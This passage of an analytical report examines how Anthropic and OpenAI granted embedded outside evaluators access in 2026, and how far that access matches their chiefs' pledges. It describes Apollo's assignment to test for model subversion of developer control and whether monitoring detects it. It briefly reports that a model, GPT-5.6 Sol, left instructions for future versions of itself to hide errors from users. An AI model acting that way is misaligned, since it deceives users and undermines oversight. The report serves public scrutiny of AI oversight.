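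That answer is candid about the fee, but the fee is probably the smaller problem. Even if a government paid for all of Accenture's evaluation work, Accenture would still be helping its clients adopt Claude. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might well meet the financial part, because it has about $70 billion in annual revenue and can survive without Anthropic. It looks less likely to meet the operational part, because it is the largest user of Claude Code.

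Accenture could still be useful as an evaluator. It knows how large organisations use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not, and as a big customer it has an interest in finding faults. But a customer may be satisfied if the supplier fixes a fault quietly, even though the public needs to hear about it. According to Reuters, the evaluators other than METR have more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture may not be able to tell the public much.

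Anthropic and Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but neither has promised to. Anthropic said the money would build capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. This is too vague to judge as a promise, because in five years either company could probably count enough spending to reach the figure.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur* reports that some critics object to private auditors altogether. They compare the conflicts of interest to those in accounting and think only state regulation would be adequate. METR's funding counters part of this objection, but the Accenture deal supports it.

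### Are six people enough?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that the evaluators would have as many documents to handle as employees do, and would have to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. Krell thought the arrangement was a pilot, and that the test would be whether Anthropic added evaluators as its models improved.

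METR's recent work suggests he is right about the scale. Its study of Anthropic's accelerating research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that pace, six people could complete around eleven such studies a year if they did nothing else. Those studies would be very useful, but they wouldn't cover everything that could go wrong at Anthropic. The evaluators can use AI to read faster, as METR did at OpenAI, but then they may have to rely on the models they are assessing.

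Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Like AI companies, banks know far more about their own risks than any outsider does. Krell thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and a process built on decades of experience.

The difference in power seems even more important. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator they work for can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. But METR's arrangement is better for the public in one respect, because bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential.

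Other practitioners were more positive. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard across the industry.

### What the public had by December

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, three weeks after the embedded team's access became public, but it is not that team's first report. METR had begun the study on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the pledge, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

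The study's terms were also weaker because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss after Anthropic's redactions.

Those cuts matter because the result depended heavily on judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it did the analysis. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4 times. Readers need the missing evidence to choose between these figures, and METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but stood by them.

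The October terms might not have kept much of this evidence from being cut, depending on how Anthropic and METR worded the permitted categories. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. If one of the "narrow" categories covers training methods, Anthropic could make similar cuts again, though METR could now say that it disagreed.

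As of late November, METR's public list of updates contained nothing from the embedded team. The list was incomplete, but no report by the team from before 6 December is otherwise known. Seven weeks is a short time for a new team, and the October terms, as reported, set no date for a first report.

Anthropic has therefore kept the part of its pledge that has come due. METR's access became public 33 days after Amodei's essay and is close to what he described. However, he promised "ongoing" access, and nobody can judge that until the arrangement has lasted for some time. It is also too early to tell whether the evaluators can verify Anthropic's commitments and report its incidents.

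### From a promise to a law

In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation based on five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Developers must accept testing and auditing.
- Developers must have embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI largely by itself.
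- The law must pace frontier development more generally.

He wrote that Anthropic had already taken voluntary first steps toward this framework and hoped to formalise them over time. He also expected good practices to spread without a law, because job candidates choose companies that follow them and competitors then copy those companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this a "cool dynamic" but doubted that Anthropic's standards were high enough to be worth copying.

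The main weakness of the METR arrangement is that it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A law could fix this and also specify who picks the evaluators and who pays them. If it left those choices to the companies, every developer could comply by hiring its own equivalent of Accenture.

Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further "in most areas", and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. The first is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that Anthropic pitched to legislators, which CNA says would override some state laws, including California's. The words "in most areas" are compatible with both positions, so the legislative text will matter more than the essay.

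## OpenAI's embedded assessors and Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, the same day Amodei published his promise about embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X that independent embedded evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced a programme that lets four outside organisations study unreleased models and training records. This is more access than OpenAI's outside testers usually get, but much less than employees have. By December, one of the four was publicly arguing with OpenAI about how little its assessment covered.

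### From the pledge to the programme

The term "employee-like" does not specify which employees Altman meant, though the natural comparison is with staff who assess risk. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired, also understood the promised access to be "continued", according to a statement Mowshowitz reproduces.

On 22 September OpenAI said that outsiders could assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it gave little detail at first. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside assessors were still bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements. He says "nobody had a good answer" when he asked his colleagues why, given what Altman had already promised.

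When OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge, though that is a guess about motive. The accord was the easier promise to cite because it doesn't specify how much an evaluator should see.

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and training checkpoints. Each assessor's access depends on a scope it agrees with OpenAI beforehand.

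The publication terms are a clear improvement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. Under the new programme, assessors can generally publish their findings once OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

### Four assessors, four arrangements

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
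| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, six people | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Findings, subject to redaction |
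| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover the right things? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | About six weeks | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

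Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. It is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or people's control over it. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not draw it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

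These claims are worth checking because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users (according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

The claims are easier to disprove than to establish. One clear attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim, but finding none in a sample of records would only make it more likely. Apollo's conclusions will therefore depend heavily on how much of the record it can search. Apollo had argued in a proposal of 1 October that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify such claims, but OpenAI limits the team to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) is fairly titled, since it presents the pilot as a step towards embedded evaluation.

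Apollo's first report will cover the incentives in training, and its second will cover the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. It will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October and had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the programme.

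Transluce examines OpenAI's alignment tests rather than its models. A good score proves little if the tests miss an important kind of misbehaviour, so the assessment is useful even though it lasts only six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which AI companies have seldom explained.

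Goodfire's role is the least like an outside review. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would partly be assessing its own corrections.

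### What assessors may learn from staff

Apollo's researchers may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The rules also require a record of formal conversations, and the assessors work on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

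To publish a finding from these conversations, Apollo must either establish it independently or get an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation of what an employee said. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a team skipped a planned alignment test on an unreleased model because of a deadline. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before the two of them can discuss it properly. An engineer who wanted to raise the matter quietly might well decide not to pursue it.

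If the engineer is on the list, the conversation can continue, but Apollo can't publish the claim on the engineer's word alone. What happens next depends on OpenAI and on the records:

- OpenAI confirms that the team skipped the test. Apollo can report this, though OpenAI might ask it to leave out confidential details such as the model's name.
- OpenAI declines to confirm it, but Apollo finds other evidence, such as a test plan with no matching results. Apollo can report what it has established, again subject to redaction.
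- OpenAI declines, and the records concern a model or period outside the agreed scope. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this weakens its conclusions about testing. The engineer's allegation itself apparently stays private.

In the last case, readers would know that something was missing but couldn't tell whether it concerned a skipped safety test or a minor disagreement over wording.

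A reasonable argument for requiring confirmation is that the engineer might be mistaken, or might not know that another team ran the test later. But Apollo could guard against such errors by labeling the claim unconfirmed and printing OpenAI's answer beside it. The attestation rule does the most damage when an employee's account is the only evidence, which is when talking to staff is most valuable.

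The engineer could also complain to California's attorney general. SB 53's whistleblower rules might protect that complaint, but not a conversation with Apollo.

### Who settles a disagreement

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, and the same limit applies to redactions. These are good rules, but a document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and the two sides may disagree about why OpenAI wants to hold it back.

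No procedure for settling such a dispute is publicly known. Apollo says OpenAI can "request" redactions, which might mean Apollo can refuse. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information.

Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can tell readers how a cut affects its conclusions and their ability to check them. This gives OpenAI a reason to accommodate Apollo, because a report full of unanswered questions would look bad, but it doesn't give Apollo the missing evidence.

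### The criticism

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most concrete complaints. She told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because staff tell outsiders what they are missing. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show, for example, that engineers were worried about a test result that looks fine in the official record.

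Nathan Calvin of Encode called the details of METR's work "extremely narrow". He was more favourable about the programme as a whole, and thought the projects were reasonable if they led to later assessments with wider scope and better access.

All three dismissed researchers saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argued that its structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted to. Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, wrote that the pledge now looked like "an awkward overpromise". He contrasted an auditor with an employee's access, who can follow an unexpected lead, with one hired to do a specific job, who may have to renegotiate the scope to do so.

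The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their view of its motives calls for some caution. Their description of the access is easier to trust because it matches the published terms. Their dismissals may have made employees on the approved list more guarded with the assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Some vetting of people who will handle unreleased models is hard to avoid, but a company could use the same power to exclude a tough critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

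Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects and the choice of assessors, but made what seems the most serious criticism, that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed this check first among an embedded evaluator's duties. The projects therefore don't cover questions such as whether OpenAI runs the tests its Preparedness Framework requires, or whether staff act on warnings like those in May, before the Hugging Face attack. Apollo might learn something about these matters during its work, but it isn't assigned to report on them.

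### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected "to deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

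Altman had set a standard himself when he promised "employee-like access". Even without an industry-wide definition, it is clear that an employee can normally read internal messages and speak to a colleague without asking first. A pilot is still a sensible way to find out which rules work, since there is no agreed standard. Anthropic also said that standards were lacking, yet it gave METR's six-person team access much closer to an employee's.

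OpenAI can fairly say that working with four organisations requires more care than working with one, because each additional outsider with broad access increases the risk of a leak. But that risk would equally justify starting with one assessor and giving it full access, instead of giving four limited access.

### The dispute in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Outside experts told TechCrunch that this scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend. According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

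Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae noted that OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, and that neither side named a request OpenAI had refused.

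The two accounts may be partly compatible. Chen was describing initial access, and OpenAI's November announcement listed access only for the first stage of Apollo's work, so the disagreement may be about later access. If Apollo never gets access to more than one training run, it could still provide useful findings on the incentives in that run, but it could hardly judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in records of how staff used them. Chen also appears to be describing the run that METR is studying. If so, two of the four assessors would be examining the same part of OpenAI's work.

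Apollo used its right to discuss its limits within three weeks of the announcement, which is good evidence that the right is real. By 6 December, no other part of the programme had given the public much information. None of the four assessors is known to have published findings from the programme, and neither Apollo nor OpenAI had set a date for Apollo's final report.

### Judging the two promises

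| Part of Altman's pledge | What the programme provides | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Four outside organisations, chosen by OpenAI | Largely, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| An employee's access to tools and documents | Selected models, code, data and records within an agreed scope | Partly |
| An employee's access to colleagues | Approved staff, with no internal Slack | No |
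| "Continued" access, as Balesni understood it | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, with later phases planned | Not yet |

OpenAI has partly kept Altman's pledge. It has brought in capable outsiders and shown them material that few people outside the company ever see, but their access isn't employee-like. Transluce said at the outset that its own access was not comparable to that standard, and EconoTimes reports that Apollo had said the pilot fell short of what a credible embedded evaluation needs. The pledge has not been replaced, because OpenAI has never withdrawn it. The company could still keep it in full by widening access in a later phase.

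The accord is less demanding. OpenAI has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, so its compliance cannot be judged yet, but its signed agreements with four assessors probably put it ahead of that deadline. It is less certain that the assessors are doing the work the accord describes. Auditors under the accord assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". METR's second assessment is the closest match, though its scope was still unsettled in November, and Apollo's work on detection also comes close. None of the four has an announced assignment to check OpenAI's safeguards against biological or chemical weapons, which the accord lists among its main concerns.
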